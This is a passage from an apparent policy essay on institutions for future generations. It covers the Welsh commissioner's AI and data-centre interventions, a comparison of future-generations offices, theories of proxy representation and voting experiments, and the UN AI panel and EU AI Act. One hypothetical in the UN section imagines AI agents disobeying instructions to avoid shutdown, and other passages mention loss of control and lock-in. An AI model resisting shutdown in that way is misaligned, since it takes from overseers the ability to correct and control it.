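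These figures come from the office itself, and it cannot show how many of the bodies would have acted anyway. The national statistics in the same briefing are less encouraging. By 2025 some environmental measures and pay gaps had improved, but poverty and health inequalities persisted, healthy life expectancy had fallen and many goals were off track. A small office could hardly have reversed those trends alone, so they reflect less on the office than on how little the Act has changed the bodies that spend the money.

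Official reviewers reached the same conclusion. In April 2025 the public auditor, Audit Wales, found that bodies varied widely in how they applied the Act and that the health system in particular had more to do. The BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* quotes Audit Wales's finding that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Some bodies had given the Act little or no explicit consideration. Walker told the BBC that he was frustrated with the progress, and his own report found that many of the local boards lacked resources and were working poorly. The Welsh Government replied that ten years of the Act had changed how it worked.

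In March 2026, a cross-party Senedd committee was harsher, concluding that public bodies still put short-term budget pressures ahead of long-term thinking and that the Act lacked the power to hold them to account (Senedd, *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised*, 2026). It wants the next government to reform the law before the 2030 election. During the inquiry, committee member Mick Antoniw warned that the Act risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise" (Caerphilly Observer). The committee also heard the Act's budget described as laughable.

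Prevention is one of the five ways of working, and much of its benefit goes to people who are now children or not yet born. Yet health bodies had cut preventive spending as demand for urgent treatment grew, which Commissioner Walker's report called "an act of collective self-sabotage". He asked the government to increase funding for prevention over time and to ring-fence it, so that bodies could not spend it on anything else.

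The Welsh Government's *Annex 1* (2026) contains its answers to the 46 recommendations that applied to it:

| Answer | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Adopted | 6 |
| Accepted | 12 |
| Accepted in principle | 12 |
| Considering for the future | 12 |
| Not applicable | 3 |
| Rejected | 1 |

The government rejected only one recommendation outright, ring-fenced funding for prevention, which was one of the few that would have protected money for the long term in every later budget. It said that earmarking money reduces institutions' control over their budgets, that preventive spending is difficult to separate fairly from other spending, and that ring-fencing could undermine prevention elsewhere. These objections have some merit. A new clinic prevents some illness and treats some, and a hospital with a protected prevention budget might stop looking for ways to prevent illness in the rest of its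 work. Walker's office has been trying to solve the classification problem, and by July 2026 it had worked with five public bodies to identify how much of their spending is preventive.

Some of the government's milder answers were also refusals. One proposal was for public bodies to set their annual budgets against the national well-being indicators. The government marked it "not applicable", saying it might limit flexibility. It accepted a proposal to strengthen partnerships for restoring rivers, but declined to promise long-term funding because that would bind future governments. This is a respectable democratic reason, but it leaves decades-long work dependent on budgets that last a year or two. Walker told the Senedd committee that the government's response could have been stronger.

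The government that gave these answers left office after the May 2026 election, and Walker asked its successor for a new response by 1 November. In its manifesto, Plaid Cymru promised to review the Act so that it delivers "meaningful, measurable change". The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales discusses that manifesto as the new government's programme. So the office has survived a change of government, and its most prominent critics want to strengthen the law rather than abolish the office.

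### The Welsh commissioner and AI

Walker chose AI and food among the priorities for his strategy, but the office did more work on food. Heledd Morgan, one of its directors, told the February hearing that AI had been "a bit of a challenge" because staff capacity was limited. She also said that the public sector had more energy for work on food, and that other organisations were already working on AI.

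The office therefore concentrated on bringing people together and giving advice. It recommended that the Welsh Government set up a dedicated AI team, and the government has since created an Office for Artificial Intelligence. The commissioner's staff sit on a group of public sector leaders that advises on AI strategy, and Walker helped with an online course for public servants. Morgan said the aim was to get public bodies to weigh AI's economic benefits against its environmental and global effects, as they are supposed to do under the Act.

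Walker's 2025 report also asked for a commission to examine AI's impact on public services, jobs and digital infrastructure, and to set a national direction for its responsible use. The Welsh Government called this "not applicable" too, saying it already had a strategic advisory group and ethical guidelines for public bodies. A commission would have had a wider task than an advisory group inside government, and probably more freedom to disagree with ministers.

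By July 2026, AI had become a "critical focus" in the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026), which gave it a short chapter. The office's most forceful intervention on AI was about buildings and came four months later.

Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales* (2026) puts the country's data centre capacity in 2024 at 154 megawatts, the highest in Great Britain outside London. Five planned sites would add about 1,450 megawatts if all were built, raising the total roughly tenfold. The UK government has designated two "AI growth zones" in Wales and says the southern one could use more than a gigawatt by the early 2030s, equal to about 13 per cent of Wales's electricity-generating capacity in 2024. AI chips run hotter than other equipment and often need liquid cooling, so demand for water is likely to rise too.

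Welsh planning policy doesn't mention data centres, although the English and Scottish frameworks do, so Welsh councils have no national guidance on how much weight to give them. The UK government expects the southern zone to bring £10 billion of investment and at least 5,000 jobs, some of them temporary. Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a campaign group, argues that such job estimates are too high.

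According to *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* (Price, 2026), on 20 November 2026 the commissioner called for a pause on approvals until Wales had national guidance and safeguards, and for decisions on data centres to comply with the Act. He argued that if councils approved several enormous sites one at a time before the government had a policy, those sites would already have committed Wales to decades of electricity and water use.

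Reports differ on how broad a pause Walker, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, requested. His office's English headline, *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, limits the call to AI data centres, but the Welsh version, *Comisiynydd Cenedlaethau'r Dyfodol yn galw am atal pob datblygiad canolfan ddata*, refers to every data centre development. A fortnight later, on 4 December, Shipton (2026) also wrote in *Countryside charity joins call for moratorium on new data centres in Wales* that the commissioner had asked for a pause on "all new data centre developments". The headlines therefore don't establish whether Walker meant only AI data centres. Friends of the Earth's October petition, *Demand a pause on data centres in Wales*, covers every new data centre, which may have added to the confusion.

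A limit based on electricity demand would be easier to enforce than a pause that covered only AI. A planning officer can see how much power and water a building will use, but may not know which customers will rent the computers or what they will run on them. An AI-only pause would also give developers a reason to describe their projects as ordinary cloud storage. However, an electricity limit would also restrict some data centres that have nothing to do with AI.

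CPRW, a charity that campaigns for the Welsh countryside, backed the call and wants approvals to stop until someone has assessed the combined environmental impact of all the projects. The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already rejected a moratorium in September, when a Labour MP proposed one, saying that he "won't go as far as" that. *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres* (James, 2026) reports that Burnham understood people's concerns but thought data centres could be a "magnet" for investment.

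Welsh ministers had been intervening in individual planning cases. *Data centre plans put on hold as ministers intervene* (Molloy, 2026) describes a September order that held up Cardiff Council's decision on a data centre planned for a hospital park-and-ride site. On 12 November, *Huge data centre planned for Cardiff 'called in' by Welsh Government* (Shipton, 2026) reported that ministers had taken over the decision on a data centre in the east of the city less than 24 hours before councillors were due to consider it.

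As the Cardiff cases show, councils decide planning applications and ministers can take a decision away from them, but the commissioner can do neither. Walker could turn his call into a formal recommendation, perhaps as part of Project Ynni, since that review already covers energy infrastructure. Councils and ministers would then have to take all reasonable steps to follow it, though they could still argue that refusing investment was unreasonable. The companies that build data centres are not among the 55 bodies the Act covers.

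A pause would also address only some of the harms AI could do to later generations. It might reduce emissions and protect water supplies, and it would give Wales time to write a policy before the buildings were in place. It would do very little to prevent a loss of control over AI or the lock-in of a regime, because a company that could not build in Wales could train the same model elsewhere.

### Did the stronger offices die sooner?

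| Office | Dates | Main powers | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 2001–2006 | Initiate bills, delay or block others | Cost was the apparent reason for closure | Parliament appointed no successor |
| Hungary | 2008–2012 | Investigate, go to court, demand an end to damaging activity | Large cuts in the reform | Became a deputy's post |
| Finland | since 1993 | Advise parliament and government | Works within parliament | Permanent committee |
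| Wales | since 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations | Standard 2 per cent rises, plus outside income | Active, with reform of the Act under discussion |

The two offices that could directly obstruct other people's plans lasted about four or five years. The two that work mainly through advice and persuasion have lasted ten and 33 years. An obvious possible explanation is that blocking a minister's bill or a company's factory makes more enemies than publishing reports.

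However, chance could produce the same pattern fairly easily. If two of the four offices were bound to fail and power had no effect on which ones, the two strongest would be the failures one time in six, because there are six possible pairs. Scotland's Futures Forum and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, which are also advisory, were still operating when Jones and colleagues compared them. Including them lowers the probability to one in fifteen. That is suggestive, but the calculation treats the six offices as a random sample, and people who already know which offices failed may be more likely to judge those offices strong.

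The offices also differed in ways other than their power. Israel's commission had an expiry date, while Finland's committee did not. Hungary's office lost its independence when a new party rewrote the constitution, which might have happened to a weaker office too. Singapore has had the same ruling party for half a century, so its centre has never gone through a change of government. Any of these differences could explain what happened to an office just as well as its power does, and ordinary government agencies also close for reasons unrelated to their powers.

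The cases are more useful for ruling out simple recipes for an office's survival. Broad initial support is not enough, since Hungary's commissioner had it and still failed, while Finland's committee had it and survived. Placing an office inside parliament doesn't guarantee survival either, since Israel's failed office was there too. Both failed offices also barred recently active politicians from the top job, while the Finnish committee consists entirely of politicians. Such rules may make an office more impartial, but they also leave it with fewer allies in parliament when its budget or mandate comes up for discussion.

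Wales may soon provide a better test than any comparison between countries, because if the new government gives the Act more force, researchers can see whether the same office, in the same political system, becomes less secure. Walker's position is fairly secure now, partly because ministers can refuse his most expensive requests.

How long an office lasts is an incomplete measure of its success. Hungary's commissioner handled several hundred substantive cases in about four years and stopped some damage that an adviser could only have objected to. For an irreversible AI harm, a strong office that prevented one disaster and then lost its powers might do more good than a weak one that lasted a century. But most of the dangers discussed so far would need monitoring for decades, and a government that abolished a strong office could allow whatever the office had been preventing.

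None of the four has had power over AI developers. Israel's commission closed long before current AI existed, and Hungary's commissioner dealt with the environment. Finland's committee advises its own parliament and government. The Welsh commissioner can influence how a health board buys and uses AI, but cannot inspect a model or delay its release. Jones and colleagues found that only one of the six institutions they studied had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. None of the four offices has had staff who could judge what AI companies were building, or legal powers over those companies. A country would have to provide both if it wanted such an office to protect later generations from the gravest AI harms.

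## Who could speak for future people, and does it change decisions?

Suppose a parliament is debating a law that would let companies publish the weights of very capable AI models, and a commissioner for future generations tells members that people born in 2090 would object. She may have good reasons, but nobody born in 2090 appointed her, told her what to say or can dismiss her if she is wrong. Another witness could claim just as confidently that they would want the medicines those models might help discover. Existing offices for future generations lack technical staff and legal powers over AI companies. Providing these would give the commissioner's opinion more influence, but it would not show that she was entitled to speak for people born in 2090.

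### Speaking without a mandate

Political theorists usually expect representatives to get their authority from the people they represent, or at least to answer to them afterwards. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey (2019), in *Enfranchising the future*, explain that people who do not exist yet can't appoint a proxy or punish a bad one. A proxy also can't solve the problem by appealing to the interests of future people as a group, because different generations will want different things and people within each generation will disagree.

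Axel Gosseries, a philosopher at the University of Louvain in Belgium, takes the objection further. Weinbrenner (2024), in *Axel Gosseries*, a review of his 2023 book, quotes his description of the future as "voiceless and toothless", meaning that later people can't join today's debates or force today's governments to do anything. Gosseries concludes that policies are unavoidably "a-legitimate" towards them, a weaker claim than "illegitimate", and that the living can at best act as "benevolent dictators". His own summary of the book, *What is Intergenerational Justice?* (Gosseries, 2024), adds that duties of justice still apply. So a government could wrong people in 2090 by allowing a reckless AI release, but it couldn't claim their consent if it refused the release.

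How much Gosseries's objection damages the case for a proxy depends on what the proxy is for. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey distinguish two justifications. Some writers want proxies because they expect them to make policy fairer to later generations. Others think that everyone a decision affects has a right to be included in making it, even if the result is no better. The objection is serious for the second group but matters little to the first. A court can appoint a guardian for a baby who has no say in the choice, and people judge the guardian by how well she protects the child. But anyone who defends proxies by their results must accept that a proxy would be unnecessary if a well-run AI regulator protected later people equally well.

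Defenders can also reply that a parliament without a proxy for future people has no mandate from them either, yet its decisions still affect them. Since its members already favour the living, even an imperfect representative of later generations could make those decisions less biased. Beckman (2025) goes further in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, arguing that some claims to represent people are democratically legitimate without any authorisation.

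In one theory that Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss, representation depends on whether the relevant audience accepts the representative. In the 1993 *Minors Oposa* case, for example, the Philippine Supreme Court allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and later ones. In another theory, a representative must be independent and expert enough to act as the absent people would. Living people can use these theories to choose between rival proxies, but future people still have no control over the proxy chosen.

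Thompson wants present generations to act as trustees of the democratic process, so that future citizens keep competent control over their collective decisions. This avoids much of the difficulty of speaking for future people, because a trustee doesn't have to claim to be passing on their wishes.

The lack of consent would matter much more for one kind of AI decision. Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, argues that living people can leave rules to distant generations but can't rule them, because ruling requires enforcement and the dead can't enforce anything. A state can punish a citizen for something she did abroad once she comes home, or seize the house she left behind. Its officials can't do the same to people living a century later, who are free to repeal or ignore an old law. Beckman also thinks it unlikely that one generation will ever have real authority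 over people who live long after it.

AI could make both of them wrong. The locked-in institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe would keep enforcing its founders' goals long after they died, and nobody could repeal those goals. The founders would then be ruling later people in Gosseries's sense. A proxy who opposed a step towards such a regime would be defending later people's right to govern themselves, which is a firmer democratic basis for the objection than a guess about what they will like.

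### What later people will want from AI

Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, distinguishes two ways of failing future people. Politicians may neglect them, or someone may misrepresent them by giving a mistaken or self-serving account of their interests. A proxy who speaks for future people can reduce neglect but make misrepresentation worse. Future people can't contradict the proxy, so only the proxy's contemporaries can challenge these claims, and they have interests of their own.

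The term "future generations" is vague. Knudsen, Ahlqvist and Taylor, who surveyed 65 experts on foresight and future generations, found no agreement in the literature on how far into the future it extends. They also warn of an "extended present", in which people imagine that their successors will be like them. For example, a proxy who has worked in the software industry might assume that people in 2090 will want better chatbots.

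People in 2090 will need food and health, and they will almost certainly want to avoid extinction or permanent surveillance. A proxy can oppose those outcomes without predicting anyone's tastes. But the proxy can infer little from these interests about how much danger later people would accept in exchange for a cure for dementia, or whether they would prefer an AI judge to a human one.

Protecting people's options seems to avoid such questions. In March 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the national climate law endangered people's later freedom, because it allowed such high emissions until 2030 that it left little room for emissions afterwards. The court did not need to know how people would use that freedom. The same reasoning favours keeping a new AI model on its developer's servers, where the company can withdraw it, over publishing weights that nobody can recall.

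Caution also closes some options, since it can delay new medicines. The proxy therefore still has to decide which options matter most, which depends on what people need. Protecting options works best when only one of two choices is reversible, and gives much less guidance when each choice causes someone a permanent loss.

Later preferences will also depend on what people do now. Gosseries points out that each generation forms its wishes partly through what the previous one taught it and left behind. Children who grow up with AI systems making every important decision may not miss having control. Gosseries argues that handing on a worse world would be unjust even if earlier generations also taught their successors to want less. By the same reasoning, a proxy shouldn't give away later people's power to choose just because they would probably be content without it.

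### What each form could do about a release law

In their 2021 chapter *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, Tyler John and William MacAskill propose research institutions inside government, "posterity impact assessments", citizens' assemblies concerned with the future, and legislative houses for future generations. Harris, in *Paper summary*, calls the last of these, an upper house, the more radical proposal. In *Four Branches Model of Government* (2021), the German scholar Jörg Tremmel proposes adding a "future branch" to the usual three branches of government, with the right to introduce bills but not to delay or block them.

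The bill to permit the publication of very capable models shows how much these proposals differ:

| Form | What it could do about the bill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Publish an objection and press ministers for an answer | Ministers can ignore it |
| Reserved seats | Vote against the bill | A few seats matter only in close votes |
| Future branch | Introduce a rival bill requiring safety tests | Can't stop releases in the meantime |
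| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence and recommend a general rule | Takes months, and parliament may reject the advice |
| Impact statement | Make ministers publish the likely effects on later generations | Nobody can check the forecasts for decades |
| Upper house | Reject the bill or send it back | Gives great power to people whom future generations didn't choose |

Reserved seats would change fewer decisions than their number suggests. Suppose ten seats in a 200-member parliament belong to proxies for future people, who all vote against a bill. The bill then needs support from 101 of the other 190 members, rather than the 96 it would need if the proxies' seats didn't exist. The proxies therefore change the result only when between 96 and 100 ordinary members support the bill.

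Someone also has to choose the proxies for future people. If today's voters elect them, the proxies have the same reasons as other politicians to please the living. Young proxies might also favor the near term. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey note that in climate policy, the young may prefer measures that help them soon over those with distant benefits. Similarly, a twenty-year-old who hopes AI will cure her illness could have good reason to vote for the release.

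Tremmel limits his future branch to introducing bills because he thinks this protects its democratic legitimacy. But the limit also denies the branch the power to delay decisions, which would be most useful here. If the law passed on Tuesday and a company published its model on Wednesday, a rival bill would come too late. A right to delay an irreversible decision once, for perhaps three months, would give elected members time to hear the evidence and still leave the final choice to them. Tremmel's design is better suited to slow harms, such as a gradual loss of human skills, where a well-drafted law could still help several years later.

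Setälä expects inclusive discussion to correct mistaken claims about future people, because participants with different lives and interests can challenge them. She is less hopeful that it will end the neglect of future people, since a government can listen to a good argument and still do what its voters or donors want. An assembly is also too slow to judge each new model. It would be more useful for deciding in advance what evidence a developer must produce before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

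An impact statement on the release law would cost little, and ministers would have to put awkward facts on record. Experience with environmental impact assessments suggests that officials may treat such statements as paperwork, and that opponents may use them to delay a project on spurious grounds. Having an independent research body write the statements would reduce both dangers, though it couldn't make long-range forecasts of AI reliable.

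There is little evidence about the results of any of these forms. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* argues that commissioners and parliamentary committees could give politicians a stronger incentive to plan for the long term, but it also says it is very hard to establish how much good broad reforms of political institutions would do. Researchers can't observe what a country with a commissioner would have done without one, so some have turned to experiments.

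### Protecting a shared resource by vote

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) invented a game, described in *Cooperating with the future*, in which selfishness harms only later players. Five players form a "generation" and share a pool of 100 units, from which each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next generation; otherwise, it stays empty for good. After each generation there is an 80 per cent chance that another will follow.

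A player who cares only about money should always take 20 units, because nothing that happens later affects her. But restraint produces more in total, because the game lasts five generations on average. Taking 50 units each generation yields an average of 250, while emptying the pool at once yields 100.

Hauser and colleagues recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants received 50 cents and could earn up to a dollar more in the game. Roughly half failed a test of the rules, and the analysis excludes them. The sample was 3,065 people across seven versions of the game, with 20 pools in each.

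When everyone chose individually, 68 per cent of players took a fair share of 10 units or less, but this was not enough to keep the pools full. Only four of the 18 games that continued to a second generation still had a full pool, and none did by the fourth generation. Most of the 480 people in this version therefore inherited an empty pool and had nothing to decide.

In another version, each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Voting helped partly because three restrained players could overrule two greedy ones. It also reassured people who would hold back only if others did, and the share proposing 10 units or less rose to 88 per cent.

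A rough calculation separates these two effects. It assumes that players decide independently, that restrained players take exactly 10 units, and that the others take more. The pool then survives without a vote only if all five players are restrained, while three are enough with a vote.

| Share of restrained players | Chance that the pool survives one generation, choosing individually | Chance with a binding vote |
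|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15% | 81% |
| 88% | 53% | 99% |

On these assumptions, the change of rule accounts for most of the effect. The extra restraint matters over longer periods, because a pool with an 81 per cent chance of surviving each generation has only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten generations.

The vote had to bind everyone to work well. When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players ignore it and take what they liked, far fewer pools survived. They also used the players' real decisions to simulate 10,000 pools over 15 generations, and found that 84 per cent lasted when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5 per cent when two players could ignore it.

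Pools also survived less often when saving them required larger sacrifices. In further versions the safe limit was 40 or 30 units instead of 50, and each ten-unit cut lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. Voting still did much better than individual choice.

In a later study, Balmford and colleagues (2024) reported that voting sustained cooperation even when players didn't know exactly where the safe limit was. That uncertainty makes the game more like AI policy. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) reviews work on other remedies, including punishment and forecasts about future generations. It also describes an experiment by Freitas-Groff and colleagues in which successive generations overlapped, so younger players could reward older ones. Self-interest explained only part of the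 cooperation, and altruism still mattered.

### A negotiator for an imaginary generation

Nobody in the voting game spoke for the players who came later. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested the effect of adding such a representative in a laboratory experiment in Japan, reported in *Negotiating with the future* (2017). Groups of three chose between a larger payment for themselves and a smaller one that left later groups better off. In some groups, one member was assigned to negotiate on behalf of an imaginary future generation. Of the groups with a negotiator, 60 per cent chose the option that favoured later groups, compared with 28 per cent of those without one.

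That large difference doesn't show that the negotiator persuaded anybody. If each group followed its majority, a rate of 28 per cent would mean that each member had about a 35 per cent chance of favouring the sustainable option. If a negotiator who always favours that option replaces one member, the group needs only one of the other two to agree. The chance of that is about 58 per cent even if the negotiator changes nobody's mind, which is almost exactly the rate the experiment found. Real groups talk and compromise, so the calculation doesn't rule out persuasion, but it suggests that a proxy's share of the vote could matter as much as her arguments.

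A real commissioner has no vote, and reserved seats would make up far less than a third of any likely parliament. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving proxies a substantial share of power than for appointing another adviser. It also doesn't show whether the effect would last once other members had dealt with the same negotiator for years and learned to discount what she said.

### From small games to governments and AI companies

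Neither experiment tests the hardest part of a proxy's job, which is finding out what future people want, because everyone knew that later players wanted money. In the debate over the release law, members would disagree about whether the model was dangerous, whether later people would value its benefits more, and whether a ban would work. They could settle by vote whether to make a sacrifice and still be wrong about what it would achieve.

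The stakes were also tiny, since taking a fair share in the voting game cost a player at most about 50 cents. There is some evidence that people remain generous with larger sums. Hauser describes an American study in which people received $450 and on average gave half of it to a charity fighting climate change. But they had not earned the money, and an AI company deciding whether to delay a product could lose billions of dollars it had counted on.

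Outside the laboratory, Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic ones had more sustainable energy policies. The link remained after they accounted for income, inequality, corruption and several other factors. That fits their explanation, but the correlation can't show that voting caused the policies, because democracies differ from other countries in many ways that are hard to measure.

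The result about binding votes probably applies best to AI, because it depends on arithmetic as well as psychology. Most players were willing to protect the future, but the pools still collapsed because a minority could act alone. AI developers are in a similar position, except that the ordinary citizens who might vote for restraint usually have no vote on a release. The American study suggests that citizens may also underestimate one another's willingness to help. Participants thought 51 per cent of others were willing to contribute to fighting climate change, but 62 per cent were, and correcting the mistake raised donations.

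In the game, a player who took only five units could make up for another who took 15. But if one AI developer publishes a dangerous model, its competitors can't undo that by holding back their own. A commissioner in one country or a proxy on one company's board could bind only some developers, and binding only some players failed in the partial vote. For a release law, covering every developer therefore matters at least as much as having someone represent future people.

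## Can today's public AI bodies do this job, and will they last?

A rule that covers every AI developer needs a public authority to enforce it. In late 2026 the United Nations, the European Union (EU), Britain and the United States all had public bodies or agreements concerned with the most capable AI. All date from 2023 or later, and none was created mainly to protect people not yet born. They could still protect later generations if their mandates cover severe harms, if they can make a company change its plans, and if the next government can't easily close or redirect them.

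| Body or agreement | Harms it covers | What it can compel | Protection from political change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Risks of non-military AI, including catastrophes | Nothing | Panel members' terms run to February 2029 |
| EU AI Office | Large-scale risks from the most capable models | Documents, tests, changes to a model, fines | A law that takes three EU institutions to amend |
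| UK AI Security Institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Nothing | Ministers founded it and can redirect it |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Mostly national security risks | Nothing | A government department founded it and can redirect it |
| White House accord | Safety controls inside six companies | Nothing | Depends on the president and the companies |

### The Declaration on Future Generations and its missing envoy

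On 22 September 2024, the UN's 193 member states adopted two relevant agreements as annexes to the Pact for the Future. The first, the United Nations' *Declaration on Future Generations* (2024), defines future generations as "all those generations that do not yet exist". The second, the Global Digital Compact, has AI governance as the last of its five objectives. Both are political commitments rather than treaties, so governments are not legally bound to follow them.

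In the Declaration, states pledge to harness new and emerging technologies and to reduce their risks through effective governance. That covers AI, although AI is not named. But the Declaration leaves the main responsibility with national governments, and the UN may help only those that ask. The one new post under discussion was a Special Envoy for Future Generations. States took note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint one, without committing anyone to fund it.

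So far nobody has been appointed to the post. Tilbury (2026) reports in *Future Generations in Global Governance* that the senior UN official Guy Ryder said weeks after the summit that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks", but that in June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund it, and the proposed UN budget for 2026 left it out. On its progress page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, the United Nations now says the appointment is on hold because of its finances and a reform programme called UN80.

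SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait* proposes paying for the envoy with philanthropic money, which would fill the post quickly. But the envoy would have to keep the funders happy. Some of the obvious donors already have strong views about AI, so critics would question whose interests the envoy was defending.

Tilbury, Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, finds more promise in quieter work. UN staff are setting up a network of contacts for future generations across agencies, and Jamaica and the Netherlands lead a group of states that presses for the Declaration to be carried out. The General Assembly will review progress in 2028. These routine changes may well improve UN planning, but they don't give anyone a say in whether a company releases a dangerous model.

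### A scientific panel that may not recommend anything

The Compact has produced more than the Declaration. It led to two new bodies, whose rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). An Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. Both are limited to non-military AI, which excludes autonomous weapons and much of the arms race between states.

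The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They publish one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They can't require companies to give them information, so they rely on published research and on what developers choose to share.

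Their mandate still covers the most severe harms. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. It also warned that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", which is close to the lock-in that would harm later generations most. The panel called the institutions that should independently assess these dangers "embryonic".

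The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published about three months later. This speed is useful in a field where evidence goes out of date within months, but it left little time to consult outside experts.

Their political position is weaker than their scientific one. UN General Assembly records show that states adopted the panel's rules without a vote in August 2025. Less than six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members and voted against the list. It was approved by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay also opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. That month, at a summit in India, Michael Kratsios of the White House spoke of "the rejection of global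 governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The United States can't dismiss the panel's members, whose terms last until 11 February 2029, but its opposition can make their work harder because American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The panel's funding is also insecure. The General Assembly told the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invited donations. In its report, the panel thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and said it could not have done its job without them. If two or three of these donors stopped giving, the panel might be unable to produce a serious report, even with all its members still in place.

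### Two days of talks a year

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year to exchange views and can't adopt binding rules. Its second meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

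*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that consultations during the preparations drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, skills and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. The governments' priority is consistent with concern for future generations. The panel reported that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and a government without that expertise can't do much about safety, for people alive now or later.

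It is unclear whether the Dialogue will continue beyond 2027. The General Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year but arranged only the first two meetings. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took this to mean that it has a mandate to meet only once more. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027.

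Much also depends on the next UN Secretary-General. António Guterres, who is leaving after ten years, told governments "Do not wait" at the launch of the panel's report (United Nations, 2026). Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that his successor will decide whether the work keeps its momentum. They belong to a centre that campaigned for an international AI panel, so they may overestimate what one official can do. Still, Guterres proposed the envoy and promoted the AI work, and a successor with other interests could stop asking states for money.

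China is building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, probably in Shanghai. So governments can found an international AI body quickly when a great power sponsors it. But Chinese officials present the new body as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which is a different task from restraining dangerous systems. It could also divide the world's governments between two forums.

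### Joining the two UN agreements

Nobody at the UN has the task of connecting AI with future generations. Yusuf and colleagues make two proposals for doing so in the Stimson Center's brief on the two agreements.

The first is a Global AI Foresight Network, in which governments, companies and researchers would regularly exchange findings about where AI might lead. Its members would look for early signs of change and write scenarios for several possible futures. They would also use backcasting, which starts from a future people want, or want to avoid, and works backwards to the decisions that would lead to it.

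The network would complement the scientific panel. Suppose the panel reports that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions to avoid being shut down. The network could then ask what would happen by 2045 if electricity companies had replaced most of their engineers with such agents. Working backwards, it might conclude that governments need a rule about keeping human engineers well before 2035, while there are still enough of them to train others. The panel would be unlikely to reach that conclusion by summarizing existing evidence, because the harm hasn't happened yet.

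Yusuf and colleagues also suggest an Earth Stewardship Initiative, which would convert the UN's Trusteeship Council into a forum for shared global resources and public goods, including AI. The council has had no territories to supervise since 1994. But its task is written into the UN Charter, and changing that requires approval from two-thirds of the member states and all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States. A foresight network is much more realistic because it needs no such amendment.

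The network's main drawback is that it would add another source of advice to a system that already has too little power. It was also supposed to draw on the work of an envoy for future generations, but there is no such envoy. The modest version, in which the panel's staff and the new contacts in UN agencies hold joint foresight exercises, would cost little and could start without one.

### Six and a half years for one law

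The EU's AI Act shows how long it takes to build an institution with legal force. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Legislators were still negotiating when ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. They adopted the Act in June 2024 but delayed most of its duties to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

In July 2026, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for many "high-risk" systems, six days before they were due to apply. These duties include managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that systems used on their own in areas such as employment, education and migration now have until December 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation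 Timeline* (2026) runs to the end of 2030, when the last group of existing systems, those inside certain large public databases, must comply.

| Date | Step | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2024 | Adoption | 3.1 |
| August 2024 | Entry into force | 3.3 |
| August 2026 | Original date for stand-alone high-risk systems | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | New date for those systems | 6.6 |
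| August 2028 | New date for high-risk systems inside products | 7.3 |
| December 2030 | Last existing systems must comply | 9.7 |

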